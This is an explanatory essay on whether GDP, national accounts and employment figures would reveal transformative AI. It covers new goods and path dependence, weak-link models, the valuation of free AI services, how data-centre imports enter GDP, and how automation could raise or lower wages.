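Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, constructs an economy in which complete automation is followed by slower growth than before. Everyone in it is identical and consumes output at once. People value an old good and a new good according to

*u* = ln *x*₁ + *x*₂

where *x*₁ is the quantity of the old good and *x*₂ the quantity of the new one. An extra unit of the old good is worth 1/*x*₁, so it is worth less the more people already have. An extra unit of the new good is always worth 1.

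At first only the old good exists. Output grows 2% a year, and so does real GDP.

When output of the old good reaches one unit per person, a technology arrives that automates all production and makes the new good possible. The two goods cost the same, and productivity in both grows 30% a year for the next 14 years. A second unit of the old good would be worth less than a unit of the new one, so people keep buying one unit of the old good, and all the added capacity goes into making the new one. With continuous compounding, capacity after 14 years is *e*^(0.3 × 14), or about 67 times what it was. People then have one unit of the old good and about 66 of the new.

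From that point, productivity grows 100% a year for the old good and stops growing for the new one. Each time output of the old good doubles, its price and the value of one more unit both halve. People have no reason to spend more or less on it, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Real growth is therefore 100% × 1/67 + 0% × 66/67, or about 1.5% a year.

| Period | Growth of the old good | Growth of the new good | Real GDP growth | Real GDP growth without the new good |
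|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2% | Not yet invented | 2% | 2% |
| The next 14 years | None | Takes all added output | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 100% | None | 1.5% | 100% |

People are far better off with the new good, since their utility after 14 years is 66, compared with ln 67, or about 4.2, if it had never appeared. The slowdown is also not caused by statisticians missing consumer surplus when the product first goes on sale, because the new good starts at a price just high enough that nobody buys any.

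The 25% threshold in the Metaculus question would still work in this economy, which would pass it during the 14 years of rapid growth. The contest entry's requirement that growth stay high is less reliable, because an observer who waited to see whether the boom lasted would find the economy growing more slowly than before automation, even though productivity in the old good was rising faster than ever.

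If growth in the output of the old good kept accelerating, real GDP growth would accelerate too, at 1/67 of the speed, and would eventually pass any threshold. This result depends on the logarithm having no upper limit. If there is a limit to how much people can benefit from the old good, as Trammell suspects is true of most goods on sale today, its share of spending shrinks towards zero and real GDP growth falls to zero with it.

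### How the route affects the total

Real GDP growth need not speed up at any stage. In Trammell's 2026 essay, an economy produces only food, and output rises 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, which become more plentiful at only 1% a year. People can get only so much out of either good in a day, so as food becomes abundant they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though food output is growing as fast as before and people have quartets as well.

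Suppose, as a rough illustration, that quartets take 80% of spending for 40 years. Real GDP then grows by 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8% a year, which about doubles it over the period, while the quantity of food rises sevenfold. If the quartets then disappear, real GDP falls. The country is left with as much food as a neighbour that never had quartets and whose real GDP rose sevenfold along with its food. The two countries now have the same things to consume, but their recorded growth differs because they got there by different routes, which Trammell calls path dependence.

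Another comment on Wentworth's post imagines a pill that adds 30 healthy years to life. If the pill starts out very expensive and slowly gets cheaper, its spread raises GDP a lot, because the added sales are counted at high prices. If it costs almost nothing from the first day, it adds little to GDP and might ruin much of the existing healthcare industry, so measured growth could even turn negative. People get the same pill either way, and sooner when it is cheap. Similarly, a sudden AI breakthrough that competition immediately made cheap would be harder to detect in growth figures than a gradual, expensive one.

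### Comparing possible futures

Path dependence weakens the evidence that well-being and output rise together. Trammell accepts that life is usually better in countries with higher GDP and, within a country, in richer years and decades. But a forecast concerns alternative futures for the same world, and a pattern across countries or decades need not hold across those futures. If we were about to learn which of two random futures had come about by 2046, Trammell says, we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

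He illustrates this with a list of goods still to be invented. Food production grows 5% a year, string quartets half as fast, haircuts a third as fast, and so on. A world that invents only the first *n* goods eventually grows at (5/*n*)% a year, so growth is 5% if it stops at food and 1% if it stops at the fifth good. Each new good makes people better off but slows growth. Yet within any of these worlds, countries with higher GDP can afford more of everything, and later decades are better than earlier ones as technology improves. A historian would find the usual correlations between GDP and well-being, and could easily conclude that faster growth was better.

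Trammell gives two reasons why new goods might actually grow slowly. The more goods there are, the more thinly researchers must spread their efforts. And where producers learn by doing, a new good may improve slowly at first because they make so little of it. He concedes that many new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown quickly. AI would also weaken the argument about researchers if it could do research itself, since the supply of research would grow along with the number of goods. Trammell doesn't estimate how often growth and well-being diverge, which would require a probability for every path that technology might take. His examples show that forecasters can't rely on a correlation across countries alone, but not how large their error would be if they did.

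### The Baumol effect and weak links

Under the Baumol effect, goods whose production improves slowly take a growing share of spending and so hold down overall growth. A string quartet, for example, still takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. If machines make other goods cheap, live music becomes relatively expensive, and overall growth gradually approaches the growth rate of live music and goods like it.

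Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn a version of this idea into a forecast. Both are economists at Stanford. They treat output as the result of many tasks that all have to be done, so that the scarcest tasks limit the total, as the weakest link limits a chain. The strength of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave output finite. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

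(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half, infinitely productive software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over work that earns half of all labour pay, or about a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in all that work raises output by 18%, according to the paper, though the formula gives closer to 19%. The result is very sensitive to σ. At one half the gain is 50%, and at three quarters output more than triples.

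Computers fit this pattern. According to Jones's (2026) slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a person today carries about a hundred million times as many transistors as a person did in the early 1970s. Yet information technology has stayed below 5% of value added in the US economy.

In the model, automation also produces new ideas that lead to more automation, so growth does eventually speed up. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions. If AI continues the pattern that American business has followed since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones's slides from about a month later show growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast version.

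A growth test would give little guidance in the slow version. Jones and Tonetti run it once with all tasks open to automation and once with 3% of tasks permanently closed to machines. Growth explodes in the first run and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so nobody watching GDP during that time could tell which path the economy was on.

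The forecasts rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was in different years. They infer from its answers that machines in private business have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the rate of automation implied by those answers is twice the true rate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

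The assumptions about AI are just as open to dispute. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

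Weak links and Trammell's new goods both produce slow GDP growth, but they affect people's lives very differently. In Jones and Tonetti's model, preferences don't cause a measurement problem and slow growth means that people aren't getting much richer, whereas in Trammell's examples people can be getting much better off while growth is slow. A forecaster who sees GDP growing at 2% can't tell which is happening without looking at what people are consuming.

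Jones and Tonetti also leave out new goods, which matter most to Trammell's argument. Their list of tasks is fixed, and inventions only provide better ways to do those tasks, as a satellite-guided tractor does for tilling soil. In their model, nothing holds growth back once machines can do every task on the list, whereas Trammell's new goods keep adding tasks to it.

Weak links may slow the benefits of AI without slowing its dangers. In a working paper with the same title as his slides, Jones warns that damage to one link can be very costly. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even while other bottlenecks kept growth near 2%. This is an objection to the premise that large effects always accompany or follow large economic ones.

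### How much depends on new goods

Riedel thought that Trammell's two-good example was an instance of the Baumol effect and required neither automation nor a new good. Riedel kept the same utility function but left out automation and made both goods available from the start, with productivity growing quickly in one and slowly in the other. Early on, people buy only the fast-growing good. Once they have enough of it, they start buying the slow-growing one, and its share of spending rises towards 100%. If the two rates are 10% and 1%, real growth starts at 10% and falls towards 1%. If automation tripled both rates, growth would still end up at 3%, well below where it began.

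Riedel therefore attributes the slowdown to what people want, and sees no special reason for it to coincide with AI. On this view, the past should be a reasonable guide, and AGI should raise real growth a great deal, at least as long as some people have ambitions that are hard to satisfy, such as exploring other galaxies. If growth still stayed slow, that would show something odd about what people want. Anyone who wanted to know how dramatically the world was changing could measure energy use or the number of settled planets directly.

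Trammell called his example "basically Baumol", but in it growth can slow even if machines make everything. Machines may make goods that nobody could have made before, and those goods may take most of the spending while their output grows slowly. People who say that the Baumol effect will limit AI usually have in mind instead a good that only humans can make, such as handmade crafts, and others reply that few such goods seem important enough to hold back the whole economy.

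Trammell also disagreed that the timing would be a coincidence. He agreed that real growth would reliably rise if AI only moved the economy faster along its existing path. But the technology that automates production would probably also change which goods people can make. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be thousands of times its present size, so a shift in spending could come at any point in that expansion and still matter. Riedel replied that automation normally means making more of something people could already make, and Trammell changed his title to mention new goods.

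A later example from Trammell answers part of Riedel's objection, because people in it value every good in the same way. Trammell compares it to books. Anyone can get unlimited copies of *The Canterbury Tales* online, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the mathematical version, output of each good accelerates until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. By then the good is free, and people spend all their money on goods that are still scarce. This happens to every good in turn, while real GDP grows at a constant 400% per unit of time.

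The length of that unit is arbitrary. If it is a century, real growth is about 4% a year, much like ordinary history. But if AI ran the whole sequence a hundred times faster, real growth would rise to 400% a year. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why growth has been so steady than for predicting that AI won't raise it. For growth to stay low, AI would have to change the mix of goods as well as the pace of invention, which is what the two of them disagree about. Trammell would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and he notes that fast-growing new goods would add to that boost.

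### Machines that build machines

The strongest argument for explosive growth assumes that robots can make everything, including more robots. Suppose there are *K* robots, each of which could build *A* robots in a year if it did nothing else. Total output is *AK*. If people save a share *s* of output and use it to build robots, the number of robots grows at a rate of *sA*, and so does real GDP as long as preferences are homothetic. With *A* at 1 and a fifth of output saved, growth is 20% a year. If better technology raises *A* to 5, growth is 100%. People don't have to want ever more of any particular good, since robots can switch from one product to another, but output of the new products must grow about as fast as output of the old.

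Trammell estimates how large *A* could become from the octopus, which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. He treats this as a lower bound because evolution may not have made the octopus as fast as possible, and because each egg has to build a whole animal on its own, whereas robots could divide the work among specialised factories. With a saving rate of one fifth, growth would be 50,000-fold a year, more than a million times today's rate. Octopuses need plenty of food and space to multiply that fast, and robots would need materials and energy, but Trammell cites work suggesting that robots could reach roughly such speeds before resources ran short.

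The argument from speed leads to a similar conclusion. If robots can do everything people do a hundred times faster, they could produce the next thousand years of inventions and new products in ten years. Trammell finds this argument powerful too, though not quite conclusive. Some research may have to proceed step by step however many machines work on it, and the robots might change the economy's direction rather than only speed it up.

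He also considers the popular comparison with the distant past, when world output grew at an ever faster rate. Growth then mostly meant producing more of the same necessities for more people, so spending had few new goods to move to. A rich population of stable size would probably use its robots to make new kinds of goods as well as more goods, so the old acceleration doesn't have to return.

Given all this, Trammell's own estimates are remarkably wide. In a world that automates everything, he takes growth about a million to ten million times today's rate as a natural central case, but gives a 25% chance that the peak would be no more than ten times today's. By peak he means a rate that lasts long enough for output to grow tenfold. He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply holds growth to that level for good. It might be land, natural resources, historical artefacts,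 some part of government, or the wish to deal with a human being. Combining the two gives

1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

Trammell thinks there is about an even chance that growth will never exceed ten times its present rate, or around 30% a year, which is the top of Cotra's range for transformative AI. His estimates imply a one-in-six chance (1/4 × 2/3) that machines will do everything and growth will still stay below that rate. These estimates are one researcher's judgment, and Trammell says he is better at producing ideas than at weighing them. But a forecaster who shared them could not treat the absence of explosive growth as proof that AI had failed to transform the economy.

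Trammell points out that outlawing paid human work, or the renting of beaches and historical artefacts, would remove some of these limits on measured growth. Growth could then explode because the average would no longer include these slow-growing goods, but people would be worse off.

Trammell does not offer a single replacement for real GDP. Energy use might show how fast civilisation is using up its resources, and he and Jones have proposed a separate measure of welfare. Real GDP could still be a fair guide to how fast life *feels* as if it is changing, if people's attention roughly follows their spending. In 2025, Trammell was concerned that people were using growth forecasts as proxies for forecasts of geopolitical disruption and existential risk. He had once argued that growth was much more closely linked to those outcomes than he now believed.

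## What national accounts miss or record late

Trammell's examples show that real GDP can mislead even if statisticians know every price and quantity. In practice, they can't see most AI use, and what they do see is often recorded late or under another industry.

### One chatbot in the accounts

When someone subscribes to a $20-a-month chatbot for use at home, statisticians add $240 a year to household consumption, and so to GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, treat purchases like this as the most direct way for AI services to enter the US accounts. The accounts leave out consumer surplus, which is any value the buyer gets from the subscription beyond the $240 paid.

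Using the free version of ChatGPT adds nothing to recorded household consumption, and most users don't pay. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, estimate that around 3% of weekly users were paying as of May 2025, based on 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million users. The estimate is rough, because those figures give almost 4% and the subscriber count seems to date from 2024. Even if the share were much higher, the accounts would still miss most use. A household that cancels its subscription because the free version has become good enough lowers recorded consumption by $240 a year, though it may be no worse off.

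A law firm that buys the same subscription is buying an intermediate input, like a baker's flour. The $240 counts towards the AI company's output, but statisticians subtract it from the law firm's, so total GDP changes only if the law firm produces more. If the firm drafts and sells twice as many contracts, GDP rises, but the gain appears under legal services. Coyle and Poquiz note that statistical agencies don't collect figures on which AI services firms buy, and that existing surveys group these services with other software.

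Better records of purchases would still miss changes in how firms work. Coyle and Poquiz make a comparison with steam power. Tables of what each industry buys from the others would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the move from cottages to factories. Measuring that move would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

Finally, suppose the company improves the model included in its $20 subscription without changing the price. Spending stays the same, and statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index stays flat, they record no improvement. If they judge that subscribers now get twice as much for their money, they record that the price has halved and output has doubled. Statisticians routinely make such adjustments for goods like cars, whose features are fairly stable and easy to list. But an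 AI service may change several times between surveys, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much it has improved.

### Prices and quality

British telecoms show how much national accounts can miss. In Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025), a podcast interview, Coyle recalls engineers telling the UK's statistical office that its telecoms price index was nonsense. The index had been flat for ten years while data traffic grew enormously. She and others tried different methods and found that prices had fallen by between 40% and 90%. If spending stayed the same, a 40% fall in prices would mean that real output rose by two thirds, and a 90% fall would mean that it rose tenfold.

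Where the answer lies in that range depends on how one weights the services. Weighting by revenue counts a paid text message for more than a free WhatsApp message with the same words, while weighting every byte equally counts an hour of video for far more than an urgent phone call. More data can't settle the choice, because it depends on what people value about being connected. The correction added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is a lot for one service in an economy growing at less than 2%.

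Computer prices raise the same difficulty in 2026. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that measured US prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter because demand for AI had made chips scarce. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, show that the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computation has fallen steeply in recent years. Both can be right, since the first figure covers all computers in a single quarter and the second compares the best chips by release date. But if the official index misses part of the improvement in AI servers, it overstates inflation and understates real investment. Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that it might, partly because companies buy these servers under confidential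 long-term contracts.

National accounts can record an improvement in public services as a decline. Statisticians often value a government office's output at what the office costs to run, so if AI lets a benefits office handle the same claims with half the staff, recorded output may fall. Similarly, in markets, when a medical chatbot correctly tells people they don't need an appointment, the missing appointments lower GDP. Coyle and Poquiz call this "output-saving" technical change, a term from Hulten and Nakamura. They expect total output may eventually rise as people put the saved time and money to other uses, but in the short run a useful technology could reduce GDP slightly.

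### Putting a value on free services

The three main proposals for adding free services to household consumption are to count what the services cost to provide, to use the price of the paid version, and to ask people what the services are worth to them. Costs are the easiest to check but are a poor measure of benefits. The price of the paid version is probably too high, because most people who use the free one have decided not to pay it.

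GDP-B, developed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, takes the third approach and adds consumer surplus to ordinary GDP. Researchers estimate the surplus by finding out how much people would accept to give up a service for a time. For example, they might offer some users $5 to go without a chatbot for a month, others $20 and others $50, and see how many in each group agree. If half of those offered $20 agree, the typical user values the service at about $20 a month.

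As a rough illustration, 100 million free users with an average value of $20 a month would add $24 billion a year, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly $31 trillion US GDP. Even if the whole benefit appeared in a single year, it would raise that year's growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. Free services would have to be worth far more than this for leaving them out to affect whether the economy had passed a growth threshold.

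Stated values have several weaknesses. People who answer a hypothetical question lose nothing by naming a large sum. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying some participants and checking that they stop using the service, but the amount people would accept to give up a service, unlike the amount they would pay to keep it, isn't limited by their income. Coyle objects that people's time is limited, so an hour with a chatbot is an hour taken from something else. Adding the chatbot's full value without subtracting the value of what it displaced makes the total too high.

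GDP-B also mixes market prices with consumer surplus. Ordinary GDP counts bread and tap water at their prices, although people would pay far more than that to avoid going without. Adding surplus only for digital services would overstate the importance of a search engine relative to water. Adding it for everything would require estimating how much money people would accept to live without water, and no amount would be enough.

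### The 2025 accounting standard

Countries calculate GDP using an international standard, the System of National Accounts. A new version appeared in 2025, and countries will adopt it over several years. The new version classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset.

The change in how data is treated affects GDP directly. If a retailer spends $1 million compiling customer records for its own long-term use, statisticians have until now mostly treated that as a running cost. Under the new standard they count it as investment, which raises GDP by about $1 million even though the retailer does nothing differently. They value the data at what it cost to produce plus a mark-up for expected profit. Coyle and Poquiz object that the value of training data depends on how good the resulting models are, so a method based on cost will mismeasure it as models improve.

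The economist Carol Corrado (2025), in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, is less worried about valuing data, because firms use it for many purposes and its average value should be steadier than that of any single dataset. She is more critical of the separate category for AI, which she says developments in AI made "next to useless" almost at once. Companies have built AI into products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. If Microsoft adds an assistant to Office, statisticians could classify the result as AI software or as a better version of the old product. A category that depends on such choices won't show how much AI an economy uses. Coyle had hoped for more from the new standard and calls the changes "very incremental".

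Corrado nevertheless defends the existing framework. Coyle and Poquiz argue that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain, shows nothing about how AI saves money. Corrado replies that it will still capture the savings, as it did for earlier technologies. She and her colleagues found that making and using software accounted for about half of the growth in US labour productivity outside farming between 2017 and 2024, and she reads this as a sign that AI has already had a very large effect. That seems to credit AI with too much, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and the figure covers software of every kind. But the figure does show that existing methods can detect a technology's effects without giving it a separate line in the accounts.

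### The productivity J-curve

New technology often requires firms to reorganise, and national accounts mostly don't count that effort as investment. As a result, measured productivity first dips and later rises, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the productivity J-curve in 2021.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. For two years, it takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians don't count the new procedures as output, so they record 90 units from 100 employees, a 10% fall in productivity. In the third year everyone returns to production and the firm makes 120 units, so measured productivity rises by a third. If statisticians had recorded the redesign as investment, they would have seen no initial fall and would have credited part of the later gain to those two years of work.

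Know-how of this kind can matter to a whole economy. Coyle attributes much of the American productivity gain of the 1990s to Walmart's logistics, and says economists still don't quite know how to define or measure such "organizational capital".

By mid-2026 the US figures were consistent with the flat or falling part of a J-curve, but also with AI not raising productivity much. Soto and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster in industries with more exposure to AI, such as finance and information, but that trends in both the more and less exposed industries had been fairly steady. Anyone can explain a disappointing year by saying that the gains are still to come, so the J-curve explanation needs a limit on how long the wait may last. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap between the more and less exposed industries, although they warn that the two groups may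 differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How an investment boom enters GDP

Spending on data centres appears in the national accounts long before any gain in productivity does. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If an American company buys a chip from Taiwan for $100, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 as an import, so US GDP doesn't change. The subtraction only cancels the foreign production they counted as investment. In ColoradoBiz, Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. US GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

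Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 differed widely, largely because of how they treated imports. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports. According to Gizmodo, economists at the St. Louis Fed put AI-related investment at 39% of growth in the third quarter, while Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thought AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year.

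Carpinelli and colleagues subtract technology imports from technology investment. For the first quarter of 2025, this reduces the investment's contribution to GDP growth from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. They conclude that technology investment provided around 20% of growth in the first nine months, though the share calculated from their quarterly figures is closer to 15%. Soto and colleagues use a wider set of categories, including data-centre buildings and power facilities. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures for the following two quarters.

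| Quarter | Percentage points added to annualised US growth, after imports | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

Most of the jump at the end came from higher investment, and the rest came from a smaller subtraction for imports. Before imports are subtracted, AI spending added about 0.75 points in the fourth quarter of 2025 and about 1.2 in the first quarter of 2026, while the subtraction for imported computers and parts fell from 0.61 points to 0.45. All these numbers depend on guesses about what counts as AI, because the accounts have no separate line for it. Soto and colleagues have to include ordinary office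 computers and power equipment for unrelated factories, and they leave out networking equipment because the same category covers mobile phones.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Those imports would not have occurred without the investment, so their effect on growth has to be considered together with the investment's. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a Russian newspaper report, wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back, citing a brokerage's estimate that such imports took 1.5 points off growth.

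Gross world product avoids this problem. A chip that the United States imports from Taiwan adds nothing to American GDP, but it is part of Taiwan's, so the world total includes it once. A growth test for the whole world would therefore detect an AI building boom that a test for the United States could largely miss.

A building boom is weak evidence of what AI can do. When a company installs a server, investment that quarter rises by the same amount whether the server will be used to discover medicines or sit idle. GDP is also "gross", meaning statisticians don't subtract the wearing out of old equipment. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, point out that firms gain from rapid progress in equipment only if they keep buying each new generation. Every replacement counts towards GDP in full, even if the company ends up with no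 more working servers than before. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect data centres to raise net income much less than gross income over the long run.

They expect revenue from the finished data centres to matter more. In their example, a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If customers used it fully, it would pay for itself in about a year. They infer that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. This holds only if most of the services go to final users rather than other firms, and they have no data on the split. Computing power that an AI company buys to train its next model also counts as a final use, because the accounts treat research as investment. Part of the predicted boost would then come from AI companies spending on better AI, before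 anyone else had benefited.

### More code than software

Research on programmers suggests that much of the gap between AI's impressive abilities and unimpressive economic growth is real, rather than a flaw in the accounts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which made the comparison group less likely to include undetected AI users.

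The gains from AI coding tools were larger on measures that more closely tracked typing. Among developers who used every generation of these tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, lines of code rose about seventeenfold and commits, which are saved bundles of changes to code, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that other people can install, rose by only 30%.

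Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't much good or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

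GDP doesn't count lines of code, which is sensible if the code never becomes something people use. But the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the accounts are weakest. Statisticians value such software mainly by what it cost to make, so if a bank's programmers build the same payment system in half the time, recorded investment may fall. The 30% is therefore good evidence about public releases in 2022–2026, but it doesn't rule out larger gains inside firms. Better tools could also ease the bottleneck.

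### What better statistics could change

Statistical agencies could correct many of these errors with enough money and access to data. They could ask firms how much they spend on AI, update price indexes more often, and stop grouping software publishers with newspapers, as Corrado says the American industry accounts still do. Coyle doubts that governments will pay for this, since they have been cutting the agencies' funding. She wants technology companies to share what they know as a condition of doing business. She and Poquiz also suggest using national electricity output, which agencies can already measure easily and which rises with the use of data centres.

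Even with more funding, statisticians would still have to judge quality, and free services would still have no market price. More funding also wouldn't help with Trammell's problem, that growth depends on what people buy. Part of the delay in the J-curve is also real, because statisticians could record a firm's reorganisation as investment sooner, but they can't record the resulting goods before the firm has made them.

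Revisions also matter if a forecast depends on a published figure. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported the first official estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026 as 3.4%. Kommersant reported the next estimate as 4.3%. A question about whether growth would exceed 4% that quarter would have resolved "no" in October and "yes" in November, so forecasters need to agree beforehand which release counts.

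Measurement errors as large as those researchers have documented could not hide explosive growth. Statisticians would have to miss 22 percentage points a year for an economy growing at 25% to appear to grow at 3%, which is 110 times the correction for British telecoms. Errors could more easily hide growth at the contest entry's threshold of 6%, since fifteen such corrections would account for the difference between 3% and 6%. Past corrections would be a poor guide, though, if AI made a large part of what people now buy free or nearly free within a few years.

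## What employment and wage figures can show

Labour statistics avoid some of the problems of GDP. Counting workers requires no price index, and a payroll shows whom a firm employs even if the AI it uses is free. But employment and pay also respond to many other factors, such as ageing, trade and interest rates, and advanced AI could raise or lower some of these figures.

### Employment and participation

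The employment rate is the share of adults who have a job. AI could lower it by doing people's work more cheaply. AI could also raise the rate for a time, if lower prices led customers to buy much more and firms needed people for the work AI couldn't do. Recessions can change the rate just as much for reasons unrelated to technology. The rate also doesn't measure hours, so someone whose employer cuts her week from 40 hours to 15 still counts as employed.

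Participation also includes people who are looking for work, and a fall in it can mean very different things. Suppose a town has 800 adults under 65, of whom 75% participate, and 200 older adults, of whom 25% do. Participation is then 65%. It falls to 60% if AI replaces 50 workers who eventually stop looking for another job, or if 50 people earn enough from shares in AI companies to give up work. It also falls to 60% if the town ages until it has 700 younger adults and 300 older ones, even though each group's participation rate is unchanged.

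Statisticians can remove most of the effect of ageing on labour force participation by looking only at people between 25 and 54. It is harder to distinguish people who were displaced from people who chose leisure, because both groups have stopped looking for work. Interviewers can ask whether they want a job, but a displaced worker who now lives comfortably on a state payment might say no. Whether she is better off depends partly on how much the job mattered to her beyond the pay.

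### The 40% rule and the decline of farming

A sector's share of employment falls when machines take over its work, but also when a country starts importing the sector's products or people spend their money on other things. The contest entry's 40% rule is based on the decline of farming, so farming is a fair test of the rule.

The table gives rough dates for when farming would have met the rule, assuming its share of the workforce fell from exactly 50% in 1750 to 5% in 2000. It covers both readings of the rule and two possible paths of decline. The real path was less regular than either and differed between countries.

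| What farming has to lose | If its share fell by the same percentage each year | If its share fell by the same number of points each year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of its share (from 50% to 30%) | About 1805 | About 1861 |
| 40 points of the workforce (from 50% to 10%) | About 1925 | About 1972 |

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) dates Watt's steam engine to 1769 and the power loom to 1785. Even the earliest date in the table comes 36 years after the steam engine, and the latest comes at least 200 years after it.

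The rule does even worse over the twenty years that the contest covered. At farming's average rate of decline, about 0.9% a year, a sector loses only 17% of its share in twenty years. A 40% loss would require a decline of 2.5% a year, nearly three times as fast. An observer who applied the rule to twenty typical years of the Industrial Revolution would therefore have missed it.

If "labour" means the number of workers rather than their share of the workforce, farm labour might not have fallen even over 250 years. Farming's share fell by nine tenths between 1750 and 2000, but if the total workforce grew by 1% a year, the number of farm workers would have risen by about a fifth.

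AI could also replace many workers without emptying any one sector. Suppose clerks, bookkeepers and customer-service staff make up a fifth of the workers in every sector, and AI replaces all of them. A fifth of the workforce loses its job, but no sector shrinks by 40%. These losses would be much easier to detect in employment figures broken down by occupation. In Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expect total US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, but employment in the occupations most exposed to AI to fall by 17.2%.

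### Why full automation could raise or lower pay

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows that standard models differ on whether full automation would lower wages. By full automation he means that AI and robots can make everything people consume without human help, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same work.

In almost any model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share, the fraction of output that workers receive as pay. Total pay is output multiplied by that share, so it could rise or fall. For example, if output rises tenfold and labour's share falls from 60% to 12%, total pay doubles. If the share falls to 3% instead, total pay halves.

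One thing that matters is how closely machines can replace people. As a simple case, suppose that output depends on the quantity of machines *K* and the number of workers *L* according to

*Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)²

In this model, *K* machines produce *K* units of output without any workers, but an extra worker adds more to output when there are more machines. In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals that addition, which is 1 + √(*K*/*L*), where *L* is the amount of labour. If *L* is 1 and *K* rises from 1 to 100, pay rises from 2 to 11, while labour's share of output falls from 50% to 9%.

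If machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that output equals machines plus workers (*Y* = *K* + *L*), each worker adds one unit of output no matter how many machines there are, and pay doesn't change. Trammell compares introducing such robots to increasing the population. If a country has twice as many people and twice as much equipment, wages should stay about the same. In practice the robots would also use equipment, so pay could rise if robots were expensive compared with the equipment, and fall if they were cheap.

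Pay falls more reliably when something other than people and machines is scarce. When land is limited, for example, doubling both people and machines may produce less than twice the output, which economists call decreasing returns to scale. With *Y* = √(*K* + *L*), the same increase in machines from 1 to 100 cuts pay by 86%. Trammell's results for the simplest models follow.

| If people and machines both double, output | Pay when machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Pay when machines are perfect substitutes |
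|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Unclear | Falls |
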